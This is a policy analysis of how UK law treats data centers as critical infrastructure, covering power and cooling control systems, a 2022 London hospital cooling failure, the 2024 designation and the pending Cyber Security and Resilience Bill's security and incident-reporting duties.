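# Data centers as critical infrastructure, and what the law requires for their power and cooling controls

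## What are a data center's power and cooling controls, and what does critical infrastructure status mean?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers for storing and processing data, along with their power and cooling equipment. Hospitals, banks and government departments depend on data centers, and a growing number of governments class them as critical infrastructure, meaning assets whose loss would seriously harm essential services or national security. Servers stop almost at once without electricity and overheat without cooling. Much smaller and often much older computers control the power and cooling, and anyone who can change their settings can stop a data center without accessing its data. Critical infrastructure status does not by itself require anyone to protect these control computers.

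### Types of data center

*Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for members of the UK Parliament, divides data centers by ownership and use. An enterprise data center serves only the organisation that owns or manages it. The operator of a colocation data center rents space, power and cooling to tenants, who usually bring their own servers. Hyperscale data centers are the very large sites of cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. AI data centers hold hardware specialised for developing and running AI models.

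The categories overlap. NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026), a draft from the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, treats ownership and use separately, since a company can train AI models in its own building or in a rented one. Ownership can matter in law. The UK, for example, proposes a much higher size threshold for enterprise sites than for others. Enterprise sites also use a substantial share of data centers' electricity. Of the 416 terawatt-hours that data centers used worldwide in 2024, *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) attributes 166 to hyperscale sites, 144 to colocation and other service providers, and 106, about a quarter, to enterprise sites.

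Renting can also divide ownership of the equipment. At some of the large rented sites that NERC describes, the landlord owns the backup batteries. At others, the tenant does, or each owns some. A legal duty on "the operator" can therefore leave out part of the power chain that someone else owns.

### From the grid to the servers

Electricity reaches a large site at more than 100 kilovolts. A main transformer lowers it to between 13.8 and 34.5 kilovolts, switchgear (banks of circuit breakers and switches) distributes it around the site, and smaller transformers lower it again to the roughly 400 volts that servers use. Digital devices called protective relays measure voltage, current and frequency along this path and trip a breaker when a reading leaves its permitted range.

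The next stage is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery system with its own control logic. In the most common large design, the UPS continuously converts incoming alternating current to direct current and back. The battery is connected between the two conversions, so the output continues without a break when the grid fails. This is necessary because manufacturers design most servers to survive a deep voltage drop for only 20 milliseconds. The batteries typically carry the full load for a few minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start, and an automatic transfer switch then moves the load to them. After the UPS, power distribution units and a busway (a run of enclosed conductors) carry the current to the racks. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) describes some newer AI designs that replace the central UPS with batteries in the racks. Some AI training sites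 have no backup for much of their load.

The settings on this equipment also affect the wider power grid. On July 22, 2026, after a fault on one transmission line, many data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power. *Large Load Risk*, by Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, puts the sudden loss of demand at roughly 3,000 MW. Frequency jumped across the eastern grid, and the grid's controls took longer than usual to restore it. There was no attack, and the switches presumably worked as their owners had set them.

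### From the servers to the outside air

Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes cooling as a chain of loops, each transferring the heat outward to the next.

Either air or liquid carries heat away from the servers in a data hall. With air cooling, fans push air through the racks and on to an air handler, which transfers the heat to chilled water. With liquid cooling, pumps move coolant through metal plates fixed to the chips, and a coolant distribution unit transfers the heat to the building's water without mixing the two fluids. The water then flows to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine whose electric compressor moves the heat into an outdoor loop. That loop releases the heat through either a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away, or a dry cooler, where fans blow outside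 air over a coil.

Some AI data halls can run without their chillers most of the time. Masanet calculates that if the chips tolerate coolant at 45°C, a dry cooler will still work when the outside air is 40°C. Halls that need colder air or water can't rely on dry coolers in such hot weather.

Cooling uses a lot of electricity. In one of NERC's worked examples, it adds 300 MW to 1,000 MW of computing load. At most sites, cooling runs on separate circuits from the servers. Operators give backup power to the cooling they consider critical but may leave the rest on grid power alone. In an outage, the servers can therefore keep running on batteries and generators while part of the cooling is off.

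### Operational technology and how it differs from IT

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. In a data center, that equipment is the switchgear, generators, batteries, chillers and pumps. The basic unit of OT is the control loop, which is described in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature of the air entering a rack. A controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, which does the physical work. In a cooling system, the command usually changes a fan's speed or the opening of a chilled-water valve, the two adjustments that *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) singles out. The controller is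 often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that repeats this cycle indefinitely with little human involvement.

Supervisory software oversees the individual control loops. The building management system (BMS) supervises cooling, ventilation and other building equipment, and staff use it to see alarms and change set points. On the electrical side, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from relays and sensors and lets staff operate breakers remotely. An energy management system may control when generators and batteries run.

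*OT security* (O'Brien, 2025), written for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, reports that many power and cooling controls have web consoles and internet connections for remote management, support and updates. A technician can then work on a chiller from another city, which is cheaper and quicker than driving to the site. A BMS may also exchange data with the tools that manage the servers, and a SCADA system may exchange data with an outside energy supplier.

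OT is hard to secure partly because of its age. NIST puts the life of IT components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15, with some systems passing 20. A chiller's controller can outlast several generations of the servers it cools, and its maker may stop issuing security fixes long before it is replaced. Even when fixes exist, installing them takes longer than in IT, where a department can update thousands of machines overnight. The vendor and the owner both have to test an OT update, and the owner has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead, because restarting a controller may mean stopping whatever it controls. O'Brien finds that many data center operators still rely on OT a decade or more old, some of it possibly too old to patch.

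The harm from a failure also differs. With IT systems, the usual worry is lost or stolen data and delayed business, while NIST lists injury, wrecked equipment and halted production as the corresponding risks for OT. That list covers chemical works and power stations. The risks are milder in a data center, which has few people in it and is more likely to lose hardware and service. But the harm is still physical, and that weakens the industry's favourite protection, installing spare units. A spare chiller helps when the first one breaks down, but much less when somebody has given both the same bad setting. NIST warns that redundancy may not be enough against a deliberate attack.

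### The London hospital failure of July 2022

Heat alone can defeat redundancy in the same way. Guy's and St Thomas', a National Health Service (NHS) trust in London, lost both of its data centers on the afternoon of July 19, 2022, when the temperature outside reached 40°C, according to its own review (Guy's and St Thomas', 2023). Each site was the other's backup, but they were close enough together for the same heatwave to affect both.

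At Guy's Hospital, the first high-temperature alert came at 11:29, at 26°C. An air-conditioning unit shut itself down at 12:18, and more shutdowns followed as high-pressure safety switches tripped. By 14:16 the room had reached 50.3°C; its normal temperature was about 20°C. The room at St Thomas' Hospital had reached 36.2°C by then, and it failed without ever exceeding the manufacturer's limit of 40°C. According to the review, the suspected cause was a combination of heat, dry air and ageing equipment. Staff tried to cool the outdoor condensers with hoses, but a broken connector delayed them at St Thomas' and they had trouble finding a water supply at Guy's.

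Both rooms were back at normal temperatures by 17:20, but restoring the computers took weeks because disks had failed and few people understood how the trust's 371 old IT systems were linked. Three hospitals and their community services switched to paper. During the worst two weeks, the trust carried out 84% of its usual outpatient appointments and 71% of its planned surgical admissions. By the time of the review, investigators had found one case of moderate harm to a patient and none of serious harm. The trust spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology costs. A request for £195,000 to replace the air conditioning at Guy's was still awaiting internal approval when the heat arrived.

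The review called the division of duties for the rooms "complex and confusing". The trust's technology department looked after the space, power and environment, and the contractor Atos managed the computing equipment. Another contractor, SecureIT, was responsible for servicing the air conditioning and subcontracted the work to the air conditioning's manufacturer. Atos received an automated warning of 43°C on equipment at 13:06 and first emailed the trust about it at 13:33.

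The review also found no sign of a cyberattack, so the case is poor evidence about hackers, though it does show how much can depend on a few cooling units. The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, uses the failure as its main illustration of why the sector needs regulation. It is a slightly awkward example, because these were enterprise sites and the government proposes to regulate enterprise data centers only from 10 MW upward. The review gives no electrical load for either room, but four air conditioners could cool each one, so both were very probably far below that threshold.

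### Label, duty and regulator

"Critical infrastructure status" can mean a policy label, a legal duty on an operator, or a regulator's power to enforce that duty, and people often confuse the three.

A critical infrastructure label is a government's statement that a class of assets matters. It can direct officials' attention and bring an operator advice or emergency help, but it doesn't legally require the operator to do anything. Legal duties come from legislation, which must specify which organisations it covers, usually by sector and size, and what they must do, such as secure certain systems or report serious incidents. Enforcement requires a body that can check compliance and penalise violations, which in practice means powers to demand documents, enter buildings and impose fines.

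The UK government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, but in a March 2026 paper it acknowledged that there were still "no minimum requirements" for their cyber security or operational resilience. A bill would create legal duties and make Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for enforcing them.

Even a binding and well-enforced duty may not cover power and cooling controls. A law on the security of "network and information systems" clearly covers an operator's office network, but whether it covers a chiller's controller depends on how the law defines those systems, and sometimes on later guidance from regulators.

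### An invented incident

We compare the laws using a hypothetical colocation site with 60 MW of rated IT load, the power its installed computing equipment draws in normal operation. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026), a planning design from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, builds sites from 2.5 MW blocks, each with its own transformer, generator and transfer switch. Its worked examples have six blocks in each hall. With the same layout, our site has 24 blocks in four halls of 15 MW each. We also assume that staff can adjust each hall's cooling separately.

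A contractor maintains the cooling plant and has a remote-access account. An intruder misuses the account to change the cooling settings for one hall. The hall overheats, its servers shut down, and the tenants' services there stay offline for 90 minutes, until staff restore the settings and the temperature drops. The other three halls run normally. Power never fails, and the intruder doesn't take any data or enter any tenant's server.

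A ninety-minute outage is an optimistic assumption. In London, the rooms cooled down the same afternoon but recovery took weeks, so this invented example assumes that the disks escaped serious damage. The example is also simple, with the operator running the cooling plant, the contractor holding the account and the tenants owning the servers that stopped. A law might place a duty on any or none of them, and losing a quarter of one site for ninety minutes may or may not be serious enough to report.

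## What did the UK's 2024 designation change?

On September 12, 2024, Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, announced that the government now classed data centers as critical national infrastructure (CNI). It was the first new CNI designation since space and defence in 2015. The designation gave operators better access to officials and security agencies, but it imposed no legal duties on them and gave no regulator authority over their power and cooling controls.

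The designation covers both physical data centers and the cloud operators that use them, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to the UK government's press release of that day, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*. The press release gives no size threshold or list of sites, and the government's definition of CNI covers only the "critical elements" of a sector, so the status of any single building is somewhat unclear. A server room in a small office is presumably not a critical element, but the announcement doesn't exclude it.

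### The consultations of 2022 and 2023

The government began collecting opinions on data center security two years before the designation, with a call for views that ran from May to August 2022. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) summarised the answers in a consultation paper, *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure* (2023). Data center operators and cloud companies said they had largely dealt with the risks at their own sites. Other respondents, such as research institutions and consultancies, were less confident and favoured stronger measures, including a regulator and penalties.

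Respondents also warned that OT was increasingly connected to IT, that its security had fallen behind, and that suppliers of industrial control systems needed better practices. Some thought that most of the cyber risk lay in customers' servers and that the operator was a fairly small target, though remote monitoring and control were making it a larger one. Some operators said that most data centers could not cope with temperatures above 38°C. DSIT reported these claims without checking them, but the London hospital failure happened while the call for views was still open.

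Security agencies also reviewed a sample of data centers that had volunteered and found generally high standards, with gaps and inconsistencies. DSIT attributed these problems to commercial incentives. A colocation operator may protect only against the risks its customers ask about, which can leave out much of the combined loss to everyone who depends on the site. It may also decide not to pay to prevent a rare disaster because its contracts excuse it for such "force majeure" events.

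The economic evidence was weaker. DSIT estimated that outages cost the industry low single-digit billions of pounds a year, when its revenue was about £4.6 billion. Even £1 billion would be more than a fifth of revenue, which looks too high for an industry that sells reliability. The estimate was based on the assumptions that an outage's cost rises in proportion to its length, which DSIT acknowledged was untrue, and that data centers cause half of all cloud outages. The UK government was still using the estimate in March 2026.

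In the same 2023 paper, DSIT proposed a law that would require operators of data centers serving outside customers to register, take security measures and report significant incidents. Its list of what the measures might cover was unusually specific for a government document on this subject, and included OT, UPS units, generators, SCADA and building management systems. DSIT also asked whether the sector should have CNI status. It expected some parts of the sector to qualify but had not decided to designate any.

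The consultation closed in February 2024, and a new government took office that July. The government granted CNI status within about ten weeks because a minister can do that by announcement, but the duties required a bill.

### What operators received

The main benefit of the designation is a dedicated team of senior officials to monitor and anticipate threats, give operators priority access to the security agencies, and coordinate the emergency services during an incident. The agencies include the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. The UK government said that if someone attacked a data center holding NHS patients' records, it would step in to make sure contingency plans were in place.

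CNI status also brings some scrutiny. As DSIT described the system in 2023, officials record CNI assets on a secure mapping tool to find out which services depend on which sites and where one failure might cause others. Such a map could show that several hospitals rely on one building, but not whether the building's chillers have strong passwords.

In the hypothetical incident, the operator could call the NCSC and expect quick help, but it wouldn't have to. The designation doesn't require it to secure the contractor's account beforehand or to tell anyone about the outage afterwards.

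The government also made larger claims. Kyle cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which disrupted 60% of GP practices, but the cause was a faulty software update, and protecting data centers would not have prevented it. The press release also promised that CNI status would "deter cyber criminals", but did not explain how. *Terrorism Threat to Data Centres* (2026), by Pool Re, which reinsures British property against terrorism, treats the sector's CNI role as a possible reason for terrorists to attack it, most likely by crude means such as fire or a vehicle. Pool Re is probably referring to the importance of the sites more than the label, but it is hard to see why an official statement that a target matters would deter a criminal.

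### What stayed the same in law

Lawyers immediately pointed out the designation's limits. The law firm CMS told clients in *Data Centres officially designated as "Critical National Infrastructure"* that the status would not bring "any immediate legislative change". Paul Williams, a merger specialist at another firm, Pinsent Masons, noted that it didn't subject any more data center deals to national security screening. In March 2026, the UK government admitted that the sector still had no minimum requirements, which supports the lawyers' view.

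Cloud providers in the designated sector already had to manage security risks under the NIS Regulations 2018, the UK's cyber security rules for essential services and certain digital ones. Data centers that rent out space had no such duty. According to DSIT, their security was overseen only indirectly and partially, through rules that bind some of their customers. A cloud company in a rented hall could therefore have a legal duty to secure its service while the landlord who ran the chillers had none.

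The government's announcement was misleading when it put data centers on an "equal footing" with water and energy. Data centers may be able to expect the same help in a crisis, but large water and energy companies also have security duties under the NIS Regulations.

### Voluntary guidance on building controls

The NCSC issued guidance for operators in March 2022 with the body that is now the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government's adviser on physical security. The guidance is older than the designation and remains optional. NPSA's pages for owners are dated February 26, 2023, and the guidance was still on its website in April 2026, apparently without a newer edition.

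The advice on building management systems is short. In NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners*, the agency warns that disruption to heating, ventilation or air conditioning could cause an outage, and it asks owners four things:

- whether the BMS is connected to customers' networks
- what assurance they can give customers about access to it
- whether they protect it as a secure system and run it from a secure area, not from reception
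- whether anyone has assessed its cyber vulnerabilities, and whether they have acted on the findings

The version for customers, NPSA's *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings*, is a little firmer on access. Only essential staff should have access, and only the rights their work requires.

These are good questions for the invented site, because the intruder might not have been able to change the settings for a whole hall if the owner had restricted the contractor's account. But an owner can give bad answers to all four without breaking any rule. Outsiders won't find out, because NPSA expects customers to receive security details under a non-disclosure agreement when they tender for a contract.

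The advice on power and cooling is mainly about physical threats. NPSA's *Data Centre Security*, a summary for senior leaders, asks whether a site has diverse power supplies and backup power, and whether its service rooms are safe from attack or sabotage. For cooling, NPSA recommends grilles on ducts large enough for a person to climb through, and mesh on smaller ducts that someone could use to smuggle things out of a secure area. NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* also asks whether owners have agreed what to do during a power outage or work on the BMS.

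This emphasis fits the agencies' view that attacks meant to disrupt a data center are less likely than attacks on its data, though they warn that losing service could have huge effects. They do give OT some attention. NPSA notes in its advice to customers that power and cooling depend on OT networks, and it tells everyone to assume that a cyberattack will eventually succeed.

When the guidance came out, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics predicted that experienced operators would find it "high level and of little use". That is probably right for big colocation companies. The guidance may be more useful to smaller and in-house data centers, which tend to have limited security budgets, according to some respondents in 2022.

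### Industry reaction and planning disputes

Operators welcomed the designation, which offered them help and required nothing in return. In 2022, most of them had wanted either voluntary measures or no government action. Bruce Owen, UK head of the colocation company Equinix, expected the new status to "help safeguard the industry", and the trade body techUK called the decision "pivotal". Both comments come from the government's press release, which was unlikely to include criticism.

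Other reactions were favorable but included requests and warnings. In City AM's *UK government says data centres are now Critical National Infrastructure*, one executive called the designation "just the first step" and asked for a national strategy on data centers and energy. Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace told The Stack that many data centers serve several customers, so any new restrictions could affect customers who aren't part of critical infrastructure. This is a problem for power and cooling because a hospital's servers and a retailer's may share a chiller, and the operator can't secure it for only one of them.

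The designation was also meant to help get data centers built. On the same day, the government welcomed DC01UK's plan for a £3.75 billion data center in Hertfordshire, which still needed permission from Hertsmere Borough Council. Developers could now argue that a council refusing a data center was refusing national infrastructure. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons argued that ministers should be able to decide on strategic data centers directly, particularly where a project was complex and a local decision would be difficult.

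Developers have since gained much of this through planning law itself. Regulations made in 2026 allow them to apply to the secretary of state for qualifying projects, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. English councils must also give substantial weight to the national need for data centers, according to Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues. Developers who can cite these rules have less need for the CNI label. CMS's *Powering the Future*, from 2025, says the designation has "significant" planning implications, but there is little evidence that the designation has decided any particular dispute. Large schemes, including one at Iver in Buckinghamshire, still face court challenges. Planning permission also does not secure a data center's controls.

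### The Data Centre Covenant of October 2026

The government then made the industry a more valuable offer on October 28, 2026, the day of the Budget, when HM Treasury published *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). The covenant sets five tests for data centers. It is voluntary, but "strategic" data centers must meet the tests to qualify for extra government support, chiefly faster grid connections. Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues call grid connections a key bottleneck for developers, so the incentive is strong.

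The last of the five tests covers security. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), data centers should provide secure and reliable computing for the NHS and other public services, work with the NCSC and similar authorities, share relevant information with the government, and join government exercises on prioritising essential services. The list doesn't mention power and cooling controls. Working with the NCSC might lead an operator to improve them, but an operator could probably do most of this without changing any BMS settings.

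The environmental test is much more exact. HM Treasury wants new sites designed for a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower. This is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so at 1.3, cooling and other overheads add 30% to the computers' energy use. There is no standard for who can control the cooling. Strategic sites should also report whether they take part in flexibility services, in which they adjust their electricity demand to help the grid. Taking part may mean more outside connections to their power controls.

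The government has yet to define "strategic", and lawyers told Law360 (*UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions*) that uncertainty about the conditions could complicate developers' plans. Bot Mutiny found no penalty for missing a test. The government can withhold its help from a developer waiting for a grid connection, but that gives it little leverage over data centers already running, because they are already connected.

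## What would the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill require for power and cooling?

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which isn't law yet, would create the legal duties that the UK's 2024 designation lacked. Operators of commercial data centers of 1 MW or more, and of large in-house ones, would have to manage the risks to the computers that run their power and cooling. They would also have to report serious incidents within 24 hours. The bill doesn't prescribe specific protections for chillers or building management systems.

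### Progress through Parliament

The government introduced the bill in the House of Commons on November 12, 2025. MPs passed it on June 16, 2026, and the House of Lords began examining it in detail on September 1, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs considered the Lords' amendments on November 24 and that the Lords were due to take up the Commons' changes on December 7. Both Houses must agree on one text before the bill can receive Royal Assent and become an Act, so it was not yet legally binding on December 5.

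The UK government plans to bring the bill's data center measures into force after Royal Assent, through secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act). Its factsheet gives no start date. Ministers also plan to use secondary legislation to set how serious an incident must be before an operator has to report it.

The bill mainly amends the NIS Regulations 2018. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) sets out the duties as they stood when the bill was introduced. Both Houses have since amended it, and the wording of the final Act may differ. Peers were proposing to delete some of the disputed phrases in August 2026, so those phrases were still in the bill then.

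### Which data centers the bill covers

Clause 4 would make a "data centre service" an essential service, and its provider an operator of essential services (OES). The service consists of providing a physical structure with an area for housing, connecting and operating IT equipment, along with "supporting infrastructure". That term means one or more of the following:

- infrastructure for supplying electricity
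- infrastructure for environmental control, which includes heating, ventilation, air conditioning, and control of dust, humidity and flames
- infrastructure that keeps the site and its IT equipment secure
- infrastructure that keeps them resilient

Switchgear and transformers supply electricity, chillers control the environment, and batteries and generators provide resilience. Power and cooling are therefore part of the regulated service, which helps bring their controllers within the security duty.

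The size threshold is a rated IT load of 1 MW, or 10 MW for a data center run "on an enterprise basis". To qualify for the higher threshold, a site's sole purpose must be to provide IT services for its owner's or manager's own undertaking. A bank with a 5 MW site would be exempt while the site served only the bank, but if the bank rented a few racks to another company, the 1 MW threshold would presumably apply.

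The one-megawatt threshold is low enough that a single 2.5 MW block of the Argonne design used for the hypothetical site would exceed it. According to the UK government, ten operators earn 80% of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its live capacity. All ten are very likely to be covered, and the rules apply whether or not an operator is established in the UK.

The bill as introduced doesn't require a data center to be purpose-built, although *Regulating data centres*, a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes that small server rooms and facilities that weren't purpose-built are outside the bill. Most small server rooms will be outside it because they use too little power. But the bill defines a "structure" to include part of a building, so a converted warehouse floor with 2 MW of rented racks looks like a data center. A structure can also be a group of structures, which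 should stop an operator from avoiding the rules by dividing 3 MW among four small buildings.

The bill also covers government data centers, but it exempts the three intelligence agencies and commercial services that handle secret or top secret material for the government. It would therefore impose no duties on some of the country's most sensitive sites, though other security rules presumably apply to them.

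### Two descriptions of rated IT load

The bill and the government's factsheet describe the threshold differently. As introduced, the bill defines rated IT load as "the maximum electrical power available" for the IT equipment in the data center. The factsheet describes it as a measure of the power supply to installed IT equipment "during normal operation".

The difference matters for sites that are partly empty. Suppose a new colocation data center can supply 1.6 MW to its racks, but the first tenants' servers draw only 0.7 MW. The bill's definition would cover the site from the day it opened, while the factsheet's version might leave it out until more tenants arrived. An enterprise site with 12 MW available and 6 MW in use would be above the threshold under the bill's definition and below it under the factsheet's.

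The bill's definition prevails if it reaches the final Act unchanged, because a factsheet has no legal force. Even the official commentary, DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), states that it isn't part of the bill and that Parliament hasn't endorsed it. MPs could have changed the definition at the Commons committee stage. The government revised the factsheet in March 2026 to reflect discussions at that stage, according to DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). In the Lords, the only amendment to clause 4 that peers had tabled by August 21 wouldn't change the definition.

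The bill's definition is also more practical. An operator can read the available power from the site's electrical design, whereas normal use changes whenever a tenant moves in or out. However, it is unclear how to count the duplicate supplies that large sites often have. If either of two 0.8 MW supplies can carry all the servers, the available power could be 0.8 MW or 1.6 MW, depending on whether the backup counts. Ofcom will probably have to clarify this in guidance.

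### Baroness Kidron's risk-based test

A data center's size in megawatts is only a rough guide to its importance. The rules would cover a 5 MW site full of video-game servers but not a 0.8 MW site that hosts hospital records.

Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an additional test to fix this. Her amendment, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would include a data center of any size if Ofcom thought that an incident there would probably affect the economy or everyday life significantly. Ofcom would have to look in particular at the site's customers and its links with essential services.

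It is unclear how the government answered Kidron, but it could reasonably have pointed to regulation 8(3) of the NIS Regulations. That regulation already lets a regulator designate an operator below the threshold if an incident would be likely to cause significant disruption, and the bill as introduced expressly provides for data centers designated in that way. Kidron's amendment would have stated the power more clearly and named the factors that matter for a data center, but it would probably not have let Ofcom regulate many more sites.

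Both routes share a practical weakness, because Ofcom has to know about a small site before it can designate it. For example, Ofcom could have designated the London hospital rooms only if somebody had noticed them.

### Why the duty covers control systems

The security duty doesn't mention operational technology. It covers OT because of how three definitions fit together.

The NIS Regulations' definition of a "network and information system" includes any device, or group of connected devices, that runs a program to process digital data automatically, along with the data it needs to operate. This covers a programmable logic controller on a chiller, a building management system, a digital protective relay and the control logic in a UPS, but not a purely mechanical pressure switch. For its new powers, the bill uses a shorter version, "apparatus which is programmed to process digital data", which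 gives the same result for all of this equipment.

The bill would require an operator to protect the systems its essential service relies on. Because the bill defines that service to include electricity supply and environmental control, an operator would find it hard to argue that the duty excludes the computers that run them, though it could argue that the duty excludes the car park barrier's controller.

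The regulations also define a system as secure if it can resist actions that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of its data or of the services it provides. An intruder who raises a cooling set point, even without copying any files, has corrupted the controller's data and interrupted the service it provides.

The UK government's factsheet paraphrases two obligations for the operator of a system within these definitions. The operator must take "appropriate and proportionate" technical and organisational measures to manage risks to the system's security. It must also take measures to prevent incidents affecting that security and limit their impact, with the aim of keeping the service running.

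This is a strong argument for including the BMS, although no court or regulator has yet applied it to a data center under the bill. The government could have made the point explicit, but the bill has no list of OT like the one in DSIT's 2023 consultation. General wording will stay current for longer than a list of equipment, but an operator's lawyers have to work out from the definitions that the chillers are covered.

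The duty also doesn't require specific measures such as multi-factor authentication, separate networks or a deadline for installing security updates. An operator with a 15-year-old controller that its maker no longer supports could replace it or argue that disconnecting it from the internet is enough. Either might be proportionate, depending on the site.

The duty depends on which systems the service relies on, so an operator can't ignore a controller merely because a contractor owns it. But if a tenant installs and controls its own batteries, the landlord could reasonably say that they support the tenant's servers and aren't part of the landlord's service. The tenant might then have no duty under the data center rules to secure them.

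### Failures that operators must report but need not prevent

An operator would have to report some cooling failures that the security duty doesn't clearly require it to prevent.

The bill's reporting rule covers any incident that has had, is having, is likely to have or could have had a significant impact on the operation or security of the systems behind the data center service, on the continuity of the service, or on anything else in the UK. According to the government's factsheet, the continuity test is meant to capture disruptions "even when network systems aren't directly affected".

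A power or cooling failure would be reportable only if it counts as an "incident", which the bill would redefine as an event that has, or is capable of having, an adverse effect on the operation or security of network and information systems. A cooling failure that couldn't affect any computer wouldn't qualify. This exclusion hardly matters in practice, because an overheated hall shuts down its servers, which are information systems. The bill adds "operation" to the definition, so a failure can count even without an attack.

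The security duty has no such extension. When a compressor wears out during a heatwave, its controller may be working perfectly, and nobody has compromised it. Ofcom could argue that extreme heat threatens the availability of the computers and that the operator should have planned for it. But the 2018 definition of security concerns resistance to an "action", and people wouldn't naturally call hot weather one. The duty's reference to continuity doesn't clearly bring such a failure within the duty, because it explains why operators must deal with security incidents and doesn't separately require them to keep the cooling working.

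The table applies both duties to some typical events. In each case, the reporting duty depends on the actual or possible impact being significant.

| Event | Does the security duty cover the cause? | Must the operator report it? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes BMS settings and a hall overheats | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder gets into the BMS, but staff remove them before they change anything | Yes | Yes, as a near miss |
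| A bad software update stops the generator controls during a power cut | Probably | Yes |
| A worn compressor fails in a heatwave and a hall overheats | Probably not | Yes |
| A worn compressor fails and the spare takes over | Probably not | Possibly, as a near miss |

Ministers could close the gap later under Clause 29, which would let them make regulations to strengthen the resilience of information systems and of "their surrounding physical environment". The clause also covers a much wider range of harm, including anything that compromises a system's availability, functionality or reliability. Regulations could require spare cooling or set a temperature that a site must withstand. Until ministers make them, Ofcom could receive a report about a worn-out chiller but have only weak grounds for ordering the operator to replace it.

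### Near misses

The words "could have had" make the reporting rule stricter for data centers than for most other essential services. A water or energy company would have to report an incident only if it had affected the systems behind the service and its impact was, or was likely to be, significant. A data center operator would also have to report an event that turned out harmless but could have had a significant impact.

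Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting "could have had" from the data center rule. She also wanted to narrow the general definition of an incident from an event "capable of having" an adverse effect to an event "likely to have" such an effect. She explained in the UK Parliament list that the definition would then match the likelihood tests elsewhere in the bill.

A practical argument for her position is that reporting every near miss would take time and give Ofcom little useful information. Data centers have spare equipment so that ordinary faults do no harm. If a generator fails to start and the next one takes over, that is a near miss the design anticipates, and large sites may have many of them.

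But near misses are especially useful for learning about the security of control systems. Successful attacks on cooling may be rare, so a regulator that waits for an outage will learn slowly, while an intruder caught inside a BMS shows how people get in. The best solution is probably to keep the rule and define "significant" to include the intruder but not the generator. The bill lists five factors for judging significance in other essential services, such as the number of users affected and the incident's duration, but none for data centers. The government has promised to supply those in secondary legislation.

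### Reports to Ofcom and notices to customers

An operator would have to send an initial notification within 24 hours of first becoming aware of an incident and a full notification within 72 hours of the same point. The initial notification would give the operator's name, the service affected and brief details. The full notification would cover the timing, nature and impact of the incident and whether another regulated company's incident caused it, but it would need to include only what the operator knows. The operator would send copies to the NCSC.

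The reports go to the data center regulator. Business Quarter says they go to the Information Commissioner, but the bill as introduced applies that rule to cloud companies and managed service providers.

After the full notification, the operator would have to take reasonable steps to find out which UK customers the incident was likely to harm, and tell them what happened and why it might affect them. It would have to do this "as soon as reasonably practicable". Business Quarter says providers would also have to keep customers informed as an incident develops, but the bill as introduced doesn't require this.

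Customer notices will be more useful when the customer can't see the problem. If an intruder spent a week inside the BMS without changing anything, tenants would learn of it only from a notice, unless their contracts also required the operator to tell them. Notices will be of little use in a simple outage, because tenants will already know that their servers have stopped.

The regulator or the NCSC could also share information from an incident report with any other regulated company to prevent similar incidents, after removing confidential material. This would be useful for building controls because several sites may use the same controller or remote-support contractor. In October 2026 the government proposed limiting information sharing abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance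 protections against AI cyber threats*.

### The code of practice and the Cyber Assessment Framework

The security duty is so general that operators will look to official guidance for its meaning. The bill would let the Secretary of State issue a code of practice for everyone with duties under the NIS Regulations. The regulator would have to publish guidance on appropriate and proportionate measures, and that guidance would have to take the code into account. The government expects the code to guide Ofcom's assessments. A code could state that data center operators must include the BMS and electrical controls in their risk assessments, which would remove most of the doubt about OT.

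Regulators in other sectors already assess operators against the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), the NCSC's list of security outcomes. The CAF has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against cyberattacks, detecting security events, and limiting the impact of incidents. Each objective has outcomes, such as controlling who can use important systems, and indicators that help an assessor decide whether an organisation has partly or fully achieved them. Because the CAF doesn't prescribe products or settings, it suits OT, where an old controller may not support a modern password system but an operator can restrict access to it in another way.

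The security duty doesn't mention the CAF, so Ofcom would have to decide whether to use it for data centers. That would be sensible, because energy and water regulators have used the CAF for companies that also depend on old industrial controllers, and a new framework would take time to write.

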